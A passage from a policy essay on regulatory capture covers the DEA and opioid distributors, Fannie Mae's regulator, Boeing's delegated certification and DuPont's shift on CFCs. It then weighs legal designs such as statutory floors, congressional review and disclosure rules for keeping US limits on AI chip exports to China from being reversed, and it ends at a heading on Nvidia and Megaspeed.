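The number of suspensions had already fallen from 59 to 5 by 2015, before the law that people often blame for the drop. The industry lobbied for that law, and President Obama signed it in April 2016.

Part of the fall came from the end of two large operations against Florida "pill mills", clinics that sold prescriptions to addicts and dealers. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions between 2010 and 2012, and for only one in the next five years. But suspensions also fell by two-thirds in the rest of the country, from about 26 a year before 2013 to about eight a year afterwards.

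DEA staff gave the inspector general other reasons. In February 2012 a judge temporarily blocked a suspension of Cardinal because the DEA had held back much of its evidence. The DEA won the case later that month, but its lawyers still became more cautious. The lawyers also got on so badly with the agency's investigators that some field offices were reluctant to send them cases.

The industry may have contributed to that caution. Higham and colleagues report that former senior Justice Department officials working for Cardinal contacted their old colleagues about the DEA's actions. Linden Barber, a former DEA lawyer who had gone to work for the industry, warned that the agency could lose cases on appeal. According to former DEA supervisors and lawyers, the DEA's legal office then began to demand proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. Good lawyers might have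 become stricter after the Cardinal hearing without any pressure, so its effect is hard to judge.

The lobbying for the 2016 law is much better documented. According to an internal Justice Department document, Barber wrote the first version. The distributors' trade association helped with the drafting, and a lobbying firm it hired wrote questions for members of Congress to ask the DEA at a hearing. The firm's founder asked the association to "scrub my name" before passing the questions on. The Justice Department opposed the early versions, but by the time the final one reached a vote, both it and the DEA had new leaders. Neither agency objected, and nobody in Congress voted against the bill.

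Even before 2016, the DEA could suspend a company immediately only if there was an "imminent danger" to the public. The *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016* defined this as "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse if the DEA didn't act. The DEA's chief administrative law judge called the result a dramatic loss of authority. The trade association said it only wanted clearer rules. A former acting head of the DEA told the inspector general that investigators would just have to hand over their evidence faster, since harm from a year earlier would no longer count. That is harder in cases against large distributors, which can take years to build, than in a case against one doctor.

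The drug industry spent more than $102 million lobbying for this and other bills between 2014 and 2016, according to *The Drug Industry's Triumph Over the DEA* (Higham and Bernstein, 2017). Most of it came from the drug manufacturers' association and the pharmacy chain CVS. The three big distributors and their association spent $11.2 million, and there is no way to tell how much of that was for this bill.

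From the law's passage to September 2019, the DEA issued an immediate suspension order against only one distributor, Morris & Dickson of Louisiana, and the Justice Department withdrew it after two weeks. The DEA then tried to revoke the company's licences through the slower process. A judge recommended revocation after a hearing in May 2019, but the DEA's head didn't order it until May 2023. PBS's *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid crisis* notes that the company kept shipping drugs in the meantime, and that the DEA's second-in-command had once been its consultant. In February 2024 the DEA announced a settlement in which the company admitted wrongdoing. According to Newsday, the company gave up one of its two licences and $19 million, which is less than two days of its revenue.

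The law hasn't ended immediate suspensions. The DEA issued seven in May 2025, according to its *Diversion News* (2025), one more than in the whole of the 2017 financial year. However, all seven may have gone to doctors and pharmacies.

State and local governments did more than the DEA to change how the largest distributors work. They sued, and in 2021 the three largest agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, according to the National Opioid Settlement (2024). The National Opioid Settlement (2022) also requires them to pool their shipment data in a clearinghouse. Until then, a pharmacy could split a suspicious order among several distributors, and each would see only its own part.

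### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and their regulator's budget

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are private companies with charters from Congress. They buy mortgages from lenders, then keep them or sell them to investors with a guarantee. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed about half of all American home loans. Fannie Mae alone was the world's second-largest borrower, after the US government, according to its regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO).

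OFHEO charged the two companies for the cost of supervising them, but unlike a bank regulator, it couldn't spend the money until Congress approved its budget each year. It also had less power than a bank regulator to make the companies hold more capital to absorb losses, or to limit how many mortgages they kept.

When OFHEO began a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounts, the company's managers told its lobbyists to get language into a spending bill that would cut the regulator's funding until its director was replaced. They also wanted a member of Congress to request an investigation of OFHEO. Christopher Bond, a Republican senator from Missouri who chaired the subcommittee that handled OFHEO's budget, sent such a request to the housing department's inspector general. Fannie Mae's lobbyists had apparently drafted his letter, according to CFO's *Fannie, Bond Lobbied on Investigation*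 (2006). Bond's staff also worked with the lobbyists to lay the groundwork for another investigation in the 2004 spending bill.

The examination went ahead anyway, and in May 2006 OFHEO (2006) reported that Fannie Mae employees had manipulated the company's earnings from 1998 to 2004 so that senior executives would get bonuses. The company agreed to pay a $400 million penalty. OFHEO isn't a neutral source on the lobbying, since it was the target, but its account is unusually specific. The report examined only Fannie Mae, so it isn't evidence that Freddie Mac used the same tactics.

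OFHEO managed to investigate the company but still lacked the powers to control the company's risks. In 2006 OFHEO backed a bill for a new regulator that could vary capital requirements, limit the companies' mortgage holdings and spend money without yearly approval from Congress. The bill didn't pass that year.

Congress finally created that regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, in the Housing and Economic Recovery Act of July 2008. Less than six weeks later, the agency took control of both companies because they had too little capital to cover their losses on bad mortgages. A stronger regulator in 2004 might have made them hold more capital, though it might also have shared the common belief that house prices wouldn't fall nationwide. The agency sets its own budget and collects it from the companies it supervises, so a senator can't cut its funding through a spending bill. BIS,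 which enforces the chip controls, still depends on annual appropriations.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

Boeing is the only American company that makes large passenger jets, and Europe's Airbus is its only rival of similar size. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that each new design is safe, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better. The law therefore lets the FAA appoint company employees as "authorized representatives", who do much of the checking on its behalf while Boeing pays them.

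The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings set it off repeatedly before the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported the main congressional investigation in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed the FAA as well as Boeing's engineering assumptions and its rush to compete with Airbus. On delegation, they found several cases in which Boeing's representatives knew something relevant to safety and didn't tell the FAA. One representative raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016, but the company didn't change the design enough to address it, according to Business Jet Traveler.

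Boeing also had a test result that undermined its case for the software. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this, and no rule required it to. The committee's staff called the failure to disclose inexcusable and argued for a rule requiring disclosure.

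The FAA couldn't have acted on facts it never received, but more facts wouldn't always have been enough. The committee also heard from FAA specialists whose managers had overruled them after Boeing objected, so the agency sometimes had the expertise but its leaders sided with the company.

Manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation. In October 2018, about three weeks before the first crash, a new aviation law required the FAA to fully delegate the tasks it had approved a company to do, unless the agency found a safety or public-interest reason not to. Like the 2016 drug law, the 2018 law came too late to have caused the original failure.

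Congress changed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move an aircraft without the pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual company employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with those employees' work can be fined. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical system, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act left delegation in place because the FAA still couldn't do all the work alone.

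One of its provisions barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern cockpit alerting system after 27 December 2022. Boeing hadn't finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then and asked for an exemption. Congress granted it that month in a large spending bill, on the condition that Boeing add other safety features. This may have been a sensible compromise, since pilots would otherwise have had to switch between different alerting systems on very similar aircraft. But Congress had set the deadline only two years earlier, and it dropped the deadline before Boeing had to meet it.

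### How DuPont came to support limits on its own product

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

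DuPont first responded much as Nvidia did to chip controls. It said the science was too uncertain to justify regulation and warned that an industry with 200,000 jobs was at stake. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat. Consumer companies began dropping CFCs from spray cans before the government required it, and federal agencies then phased out most of that use. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed further restrictions, and DuPont helped set up a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to fight them.

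In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFC production. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their production by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont said it had followed the science. Its chairman said that as soon as hard evidence appeared, "we didn't hesitate to act", and the timing supports this. In a 1988 letter quoted by a campaign group in *Du Pont*, the company still denied any need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, a scientific panel that included one of DuPont's researchers reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and management decided on the phase-out within a week.

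The 1986 decision fits less well. British scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. DuPont's scientists ran their own models in 1986 and concluded that rising production would do serious damage, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company also had commercial reasons to welcome a limit.

CFCs had become a poor business. The spray-can restrictions had left American factories with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted prices had been flat for more than a decade. The likely substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. They were also harder to make, so fewer companies could compete. But no customer would pay those prices while CFCs were still for sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

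Some accounts go further and suggest that DuPont backed the treaty because it had substitutes ready. According to Dialogue Earth, the company had identified the leading one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested this claim by counting US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 substitutes. She compared these counts with those for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone.

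Few patents covered the substitutes before 1987, and the number wasn't rising. After the treaty it grew by about 400% relative to the comparison chemicals, or by about 135% under a different statistical method. The rise was gradual and began in 1989, which suggests that companies hadn't been hiding finished inventions, since they should have rushed to patent those as soon as governments signed. Chemists had known of these molecules for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were poisonous and how they would work in millions of existing machines. In 1986, DuPont therefore had a head start rather than a finished product, and good reason to think it could develop the substitutes sooner than most of its competitors.

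The prospect of regulation probably mattered most. DuPont had known since the late 1970s that substitutes would cost more, and it cut its research on them in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to restrict CFCs further. Then the Antarctic ozone hole alarmed the public, and the EPA said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs came to believe that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because European governments hadn't restricted spray cans as the United States had. A treaty would bind DuPont's European rivals too, and its terms were milder than what the EPA wanted.

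So science influenced DuPont partly by making regulation more likely. Profits mattered too, but profits alone can't explain the timing. Maxwell and Briscoe got much of their information from DuPont officials, who might have wanted to look principled or shrewd. However, the company's record of starting and stopping research doesn't depend on those officials' memories.

Supporting the treaty didn't give DuPont control over what followed. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline up to 1995. Congress taxed the extra profits companies made from scarce CFCs. Electronics manufacturers, who bought DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards altogether. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua.

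### Why did DuPont accept limits when the others resisted?

DuPont took different positions at different times, so it is possible to compare the company with itself as well as with the others.

| | What stricter control threatened | What the firm could gain from it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug distributors, 2007–2016 | Sales, and the sudden closure of a warehouse | Little | Resisted |
| Fannie Mae, 2004 | Its growth, and bonuses tied to earnings | Little | Resisted |
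| Boeing, 2018 | Time in its race with Airbus | Little | Sought more delegation |
| DuPont on CFCs, 1975 | A growing business | Little, as substitutes weren't ready | Resisted |
| DuPont on CFCs, 1986 | A business with thin margins | A market for expensive substitutes, with rivals under the same limits | Accepted |
| DuPont on HCFCs, 1990 | Its new substitutes | Little | Resisted, then partly gave way |

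The last row concerns HCFCs, a group of substitutes that still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with them. When environmental groups proposed a ban, the company told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. DuPont had praised the regulation that created its market, but it went back to opposing regulation when the ban threatened to shrink that market.

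A dominant firm seems most likely to accept a control when it has something better to sell and the control binds its competitors too, especially if it expects a harsher rule otherwise. Nvidia's position on chip sales to China looks more like DuPont's in 1975. A US ban costs Nvidia sales without creating demand for another of its products, and it doesn't restrict Huawei. American makers of chipmaking equipment are closer to the DuPont of 1986, since they have asked the US government to apply the same rules to their foreign rivals.

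The pattern is plausible, but six rows from four industries can't establish it. The science, the price of CFCs and the politics all changed for DuPont between 1975 and 1986, and a single case can't separate their effects. The cases of the distributors, Fannie Mae and Boeing are also well documented because something went terribly wrong, and lawsuits and official investigations exposed the companies' internal emails. A regulator that depends on a powerful firm for decades without a disaster leaves no such record, so it is much less likely to appear in this comparison.

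Aviation shows the problem with judging delegation by its known failures. The FAA had relied on company employees for decades before the 737 MAX made the practice look reckless, and American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a fatal accident. Many other things made flying safer in those years, so this record doesn't vindicate delegation. To find out how often dependence on a few firms leads to weak regulation, a researcher would have to choose industries by how concentrated they are, before knowing how their regulators performed. George Stigler avoided selecting cases by outcome in his study of truck weight limits by comparing every state, instead of only those where the railways had won.

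## Which legal designs make a control harder to undo?

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once it expected to profit from the limits. Nvidia has no similar reason to accept limits on its sales to China, so chip controls have to last even though the seller wants them removed. Most US chip controls are poorly protected against reversal. For example, BIS dropped its three-year-old policy on chips as strong as the H200 less than six weeks after Trump announced the change.

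Legislators and lawyers have proposed many ways to make a control harder to undo. Most of them require more people to agree before a control can be removed. The drawback is that this protects bad controls as well as good ones.

### How much does a second consent help?

Suppose that one official can lift a control, and that there is a 30% chance in any year that he will. The control has a 70% chance of surviving each year, so its chance of lasting five years is:

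0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

Now suppose that a second body also has to agree. If it too has a 30% chance of agreeing in any year, and the two decide independently, both will agree in only 9% of years (0.3 × 0.3). The yearly chance of survival rises to 91%, and the chance of lasting five years becomes:

0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 62%

These odds are invented, and it is generous to assume that the two bodies decide independently, because a company that wants the control lifted will lobby both, probably at the same time and with the same arguments. The table shows different rates at which the second body agrees once the first has, with each body still agreeing in 30% of years overall.

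| Chance that the second body agrees if the first does | Yearly chance of reversal | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 9% | 62% |
| 60% | 18% | 37% |
| 90% | 27% | 21% |
| No second consent needed | 30% | 17% |

The 90% row could describe a company that campaigns one year in three. Suppose each body agreed 90% of the time during a campaign and never at other times. Each would still agree in 30% of years, but nearly always in the same years, so requiring the second consent would add almost no protection.

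Requiring a second person's consent therefore helps most when the company can't win that person over in the same way as the first. Jensen Huang's access to Trump was valuable at BIS because the head of BIS answers to the president. It didn't persuade Elizabeth Warren, but the law gave her no say in the H200 decision.

If a control does more harm than good, requiring two consents to repeal it also raises its chance of lasting five years from 17% to 62%. Requiring two consents to adopt a control delays new ones. If one body has a 30% chance each year of adopting a control that the country needs, the average wait is a little over three years. If two independent bodies, each with that chance, must both agree, the average wait is 11 years, and Nvidia would release several generations of chips in that time.

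A law could reduce the delay by requiring two consents to loosen a control but only one to tighten it. Officials could then adopt new controls as quickly as before, and the controls would last longer. But restrictions would pile up, because officials could add them easily and would struggle to remove those that had stopped working.

### Statutory floors

A statutory floor makes a control harder to undo because Congress must also agree to the change. If the law requires BIS to refuse a licence, neither BIS nor the president can lawfully grant one, however persuasive the company is in private. The company has to get Congress to change the law through a bill that other people can read.

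The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) shows how such a floor might work. It would require BIS to deny every licence to sell China a data centre chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more. The administration had set itself the same limit in January, so the main effect would be to stop officials from raising it.

Technical limits go out of date, as the 1998 law on computer exports showed. Mast's text would bar changes to its thresholds until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. After that, BIS could change them if the change did not harm national security, BIS had consulted Congress at least 30 days ahead, and a committee of several departments approved by majority vote.

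BIS would also have to refuse all licences for weaker controlled chips, such as the H200, until two weeks after the strategy arrived. This is a clever feature because delay prolongs the refusals, so an administration that wanted to sell chips would have to finish the strategy first.

The lock also makes it harder to close gaps. Mast's ban has lower limits for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, to stop companies from designing new products just under the main threshold. Those limits depend only on processing performance and performance density, so a new chip that matched the H20 on both would escape the ban, however fast its memory was. It would still need a licence, which Congress could review and BIS could refuse under its ordinary powers. But BIS couldn't add memory speed to the statutory ban until the lock ended.

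#### Should a floor expire?

The paragraph of Mast's amendment that bans the strongest chips has no end date, unlike the 18-month ban that Congress was considering in December. An expiry date forces Congress to look at the evidence again. It may also win over members who remember how long the satellite law stayed in force after it stopped being useful.

However, if a ban has an expiry date, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. Nvidia needs a new law to remove a permanent ban, but it can end a temporary one by stopping Congress from renewing it, and a single committee chair may be able to block the renewal. An 18-month ban would need three renewals to last five years. If each renewal had an 80% chance of passing, the ban would have a 51% chance of lasting that long. If each had a 50% chance, the ban's chance would be about 13%, which is lower than for the control that one official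 could lift at will.

BIS's own rules would still apply after the ban lapsed, but the officials the floor was meant to restrain could change them. A term of five or six years would at least outlast the president who signed the law and give the next Congress time to see what had happened.

#### How a floor can fail

Congress can drop a statutory floor before it becomes law, as it did with the GAIN AI Act, or abandon one through a later large bill, as it did with the deadline for Boeing's cockpit alerts.

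A president can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump took office three days later and told the Justice Department not to enforce it, then extended that instruction several times while his administration arranged a sale. Companies that rely on such an instruction take a risk, since a later administration could prosecute them. But the TikTok case shows that a large majority in Congress and a victory in court don't guarantee that a ban takes effect.

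A ban on chip licences might be even harder to enforce in court. Mast's text would become part of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts BIS's decisions from the usual court review. If BIS granted a forbidden licence, neither the exporter nor the buyer would have reason to sue, and it isn't clear that anyone else could.

### Congressional review

Congress could instead leave licensing to officials but give itself a chance to stop particular sales. The model is the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which requires the president to notify Congress of major weapons sales, usually 30 days before completing them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply a similar procedure to chips such as the H200.

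The arms sales procedure used to give Congress more power. From 1974, the two chambers could block a sale by passing a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn an executive decision this way, because anything with the force of law has to pass both chambers and go to the president. In 1986, Congress rewrote the arms sales law to comply. To stop a sale now, Congress has to pass a joint resolution that the president, who wants the sale, will almost certainly veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

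Congress has never blocked an arms sale with such a resolution. Members had introduced 127 of them by December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Only one became law, and it merely delayed a sale to Jordan.

*Chadha* can't be the whole explanation, because Congress didn't block any sales under the easier procedure either. Members introduced 171 resolutions of the older kind, and both chambers voted on only one of them. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against selling surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate voted 52 to 48 to let the sale go ahead. The threat of a congressional veto may still have discouraged presidents from proposing some sales, which wouldn't show up in these figures.

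Opponents came closest to blocking a sale in 1986, when President Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted 73 to 22 to block it, and the House agreed by 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution but removed the most controversial items, 200 Stinger launchers and 600 missiles for them. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of the two-thirds needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) cites this as one of several cases in which opposition in Congress changed a sale it couldn't stop. In 1981, too, Reagan won over the Senate only after making written commitments about how that year's sale would work.

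Much of this bargaining happens before the 30 days begin. The State Department informally tells the relevant committees about a planned sale, typically 20 to 40 days ahead, and usually waits if a senior member objects. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) argues that these informal "holds" matter more than the formal vote. But they are only a custom, so the State Department can go ahead despite a hold, and an administration with less regard for the committees would lose little by doing so.

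Presidents can also skip the formal review by declaring an emergency, which the law doesn't define. In May 2019 the first Trump administration did this for 22 arms transfers worth more than $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In February 2025 the second Trump administration used the exception for a $675.7 million sale of munitions to Israel, although it didn't expect deliveries to begin until 2028.

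The review procedure in Mast's text avoids some of these weaknesses because it has no emergency exception and covers every licence for a controlled chip. Under the arms sales law, by contrast, many transfers fall below the value at which the president has to notify Congress. Between January 2017 and 2020, the State Department approved 4,221 such transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, worth more than $11 billion.

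But the two-thirds requirement would remain, so a president who wanted to sell H200s to China could probably do so. Review would delay the sale and draw publicity, but that matters less once he has decided to accept the criticism.

#### Requiring Congress to say yes

*Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2025) proposes reversing the procedure, so that the riskiest arms sales could go ahead only if Congress approved them. Joe Biden suggested this as a senator in 1986, and members of both parties backed bills to do it in 2021. The design is compatible with *Chadha* because an approval would pass through both chambers and go to the president like any other law.

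Giroti describes the change to an approval rule as lowering the threshold from 67 votes to 51 in the Senate and from 290 to 218 in the House, but the higher numbers are the votes needed to block a sale and the lower ones are the votes needed to permit it. Today the president can save a sale with the support of 34 senators. Under an approval rule, supporters would need 51. They might need 60 unless the law also limited debate, because senators can otherwise block most bills by refusing to end debate.

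Requiring Congress to approve export sales would be a much bigger obstacle for a company like Nvidia than allowing Congress to disapprove them. In 2025 Nvidia benefited from how easily congressional leaders can let a measure die. If sales needed approval, the same inaction would block them.

The main objection to requiring congressional approval is that Congress is slow and already overloaded. A coalition of campaign groups estimated that the 2021 Senate bill would have required votes on about 60 arms sales a year, and that Congress could have combined many of those votes. Chip sales to China might need fewer votes, since Washington had approved only ten Chinese buyers for the H200 by the summer of 2026. Gridlock is also a bigger problem for arms sales, where an ally under attack may need weapons quickly, than for chip sales to a rival. But an approval rule would work poorly for exports to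 friendly countries, where a seller might lose a harmless order because Congress was busy.

Giving Congress more power also gives companies and their allies more reason to lobby it in public. A few days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, around a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on it within two days. Two of the posts had the same typo. According to Khawam, the publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm but didn't establish who paid for the campaign, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed any connection to it. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2.

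### Who should hold the licensing power?

The Commerce Department helps American companies sell abroad and, through BIS, stops some of those sales. These two jobs can conflict. Under the Export Control Reform Act, officials are to consider the economic impact before they impose a control. A commerce secretary who approves a large sale can therefore claim credit for exports, while any harm may appear years later and be someone else's responsibility.

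This arrangement is defensible. An agency that didn't have to consider lost sales would probably restrict too much, and BIS needs close contact with industry to understand what it regulates. Moving the power to the Defense Department would replace one bias with another, and the State Department's years in charge of satellite exports don't strongly support moving it there.

Congress could instead give other departments a stronger vote. A Commerce official now makes the first decision on a disputed licence, subject to appeal. Mast's proposal to require a majority vote on threshold changes would prevent Commerce from making them alone. This should help when companies are too close to one bureau, or when its head ignores his colleagues' objections, as Jeffrey Kessler reportedly did over the H200.

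It does much less when the company has persuaded the president. The secretaries of commerce, defence, energy and state all work for him, and he can dismiss any of them, so their consents are close to the 90% row in the earlier example.

#### An independent agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress could get round this problem by giving a power to a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

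The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority held that the president must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises executive power, because they must answer to him. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new chip commission would have no such tradition, and it would write binding rules and enforce them against companies, both of which the Court treats as executive power.

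Congress can still set rules for how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several options, including requiring a minimum number of members for any decision and requiring more than a simple majority. The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees.

These rules could protect a chip control well if the law made refusal the default. Suppose a commission has five members, a licence to sell to China needs four votes, and the president can count on three. He could dismiss the two opponents, but he would still have only three votes until the Senate confirmed replacements. If the law instead allowed sales unless a majority objected, dismissing members would make sales easier.

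A commission without enough members can't undo a control, but it also can't do anything else, such as close a new loophole or license a harmless sale to an ally. The Congressional Research Service warns that such procedures may reduce an agency's ability to act quickly, "or at all".

Congress can also protect an agency's funding. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a law that funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the Federal Reserve instead of through yearly spending bills. The agency that supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still raises its own money, even though the Court removed its director's job protection in 2021. Similar funding for BIS would stop a company's allies in Congress from threatening its budget, but it would also make it harder for Congress to use the budget against a bureau that is too generous to industry.

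### Keeping the government's hands off the revenue

A government that takes 25% of chip sales to China has a financial reason to allow them. If sales reached $10 billion a year, stopping them would cost the Treasury $2.5 billion a year. The money doesn't go to BIS, so the officials who review licences gain nothing directly. But the president would have to explain the lost revenue if he stopped the sales.

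Defenders of a fee could argue that it discourages sales, as a tax on pollution discourages pollution. That is true only if the government sets the rate to limit the harm. With invented numbers, the conflict looks like this:

| Rate | Sales to China | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 25% | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | None | None |

A government should choose 50%, or ban the sales, if it thinks the chips are dangerous, and 25% if it wants money. Trump's move from 50% to 25% in his talks with Huang doesn't show which aim he had.

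The bans on export taxes and licence fees haven't prevented this arrangement, because the administration collects its 25% as an import tariff. Critics have questioned whether that is legal, but Nvidia, which has the clearest right to challenge the tariff, has little reason to attack the arrangement that lets it sell.

Congress could close the gap by forbidding officials to make any licence depend on a payment, including a tariff that applies only to goods awaiting export. The government would lose little, since a control that protects national security shouldn't need to raise money. If Congress wanted the industry to pay for BIS's work, it could charge chipmakers according to their American sales, so that BIS's income didn't rise when it approved exports.

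A ban on payments wouldn't remove every incentive of this kind. A president could still ask for a new factory or an investment pledge without putting the request in writing. The ban also wouldn't affect tax revenue from Nvidia's profits, which rises with its sales in any country.

### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

Disclosure is meant to reduce the influence companies gain from knowing things others don't. The public learned how many AI chips BIS had approved for China only because one committee chairman chose to release the records. A law could require BIS to publish the same information every six months, which would leave time for commercial details to become less sensitive.

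Under Mast's text, before BIS approved a licence, it would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed licence with all its conditions, and the analysis behind BIS's claim that the sale was safe. The director of national intelligence could add a competing assessment. Members of Congress would no longer have to rely on what the company told them, but the public would still see none of this material unless a committee published it.

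The text also omits how the conditions came about. Tim Teter's work on the H200 terms became public only because a committee questioned him months later. For most pending rules, the Federal Communications Commission requires anyone who meets its officials to discuss them to file a public summary, usually within two business days. BIS could require the same, with a confidential version for trade secrets.

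Such rules have drawbacks. Engineers may be less frank if they expect competitors to read a summary of what they said, and BIS needs their help. Chinese officials could also learn which conditions American companies find hardest to meet. People who want to avoid a record can usually do so, for instance by talking to the White House instead of the agency.

Conflict-of-interest law deals with a different problem, that officials may gain personally from their decisions. Federal employees already commit a crime if they work on a matter in which they have a financial interest, such as a licence for a company whose shares they own. This law doesn't apply to the president or vice president. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled, and senior ones must wait at least a year before lobbying their old department.

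The lifetime ban covers a licence but generally not a broad rule, so an official who helped set a performance threshold could later join a chipmaker and argue for raising it. Congress could extend the ban to such rules, at least for a few years. BIS would then find it harder to hire engineers, who can earn far more in the chip industry and might not want to give up the chance to return. Stricter rules also do little about an official who has come to share the company's views.

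### A formal role for outside groups

Someone has to use the information that disclosure produces. In *Tripartism* (1991), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving a chosen public-interest group access to everything the regulator sees, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. A company that had won over the regulator would then have to win over the group as well.

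For the H200 licences, this would have put a third party on the call in which Teter told officials what Chinese buyers would accept. That person could have asked whether anyone planned to inspect the data centres. A right to sue would also help strengthen statutory floors, because someone outside the government could challenge a licence that the law forbids.

Ayres and Braithwaite knew that companies might capture the public interest group too. They proposed letting other groups compete for its place, so that members or rivals could replace it if it became too friendly with the companies. This works best when the public can see what the group does. Export licensing involves classified intelligence and trade secrets, so only people with security clearances could take part, and outsiders would struggle to judge how well they did it.

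It is also hard to say who represents the public on chip exports. National security think tanks tend to favour strict controls, and some advocacy groups get money from AI companies that would benefit from them. Giving one of these groups a seat could replace Nvidia's influence with somebody else's. A safer version might start by giving groups access to licence records and a right to submit written objections, and leave out the right to sue until it was clear how they used the first two.

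### Giving chip customers a stake

A control is easier to defend when rich companies would lose money if it were removed. GAIN AI would have given American chip buyers that kind of stake by giving them priority over Chinese buyers. Mast's text offers them only a certification from BIS that a sale won't reduce their supply of chips or memory.

The text would also let approved American cloud companies ship controlled chips to their own data centres in most other countries without the usual licences. In return, they would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, check their customers and accept yearly audits or attestations. No more than 10% of their ownership could be held by companies based in China or other countries of concern. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would then have a reason to defend the law against Nvidia, because repeal would end their exemption.

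Only this design creates a permanent lobby for a control, which is also its main danger. Companies that benefit from a rule will push to extend it in ways that help them, whether or not that improves security. Large cloud companies could afford the audits more easily than small ones, so the exemption could also protect them from competition. George Stigler described railways supporting truck weight limits for much the same reason.

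Customers are also unreliable allies. GAIN AI failed despite support from Microsoft and Amazon, which both still need Nvidia's chips. Priority for American buyers is valuable only while chips are scarce. If supply caught up with demand, customers would have little reason to defend that priority, just when Nvidia had more chips to sell and more reason to want the Chinese market back.

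## Can a control work without relying on one firm?

Even when a law forbids officials to approve a sale, someone still has to notice if a chip reaches the wrong buyer. The US government has mostly relied on Nvidia to do that for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that once employed Alice Huang, are the most detailed example so far of how well this works.

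### Nvidia and Megaspeed

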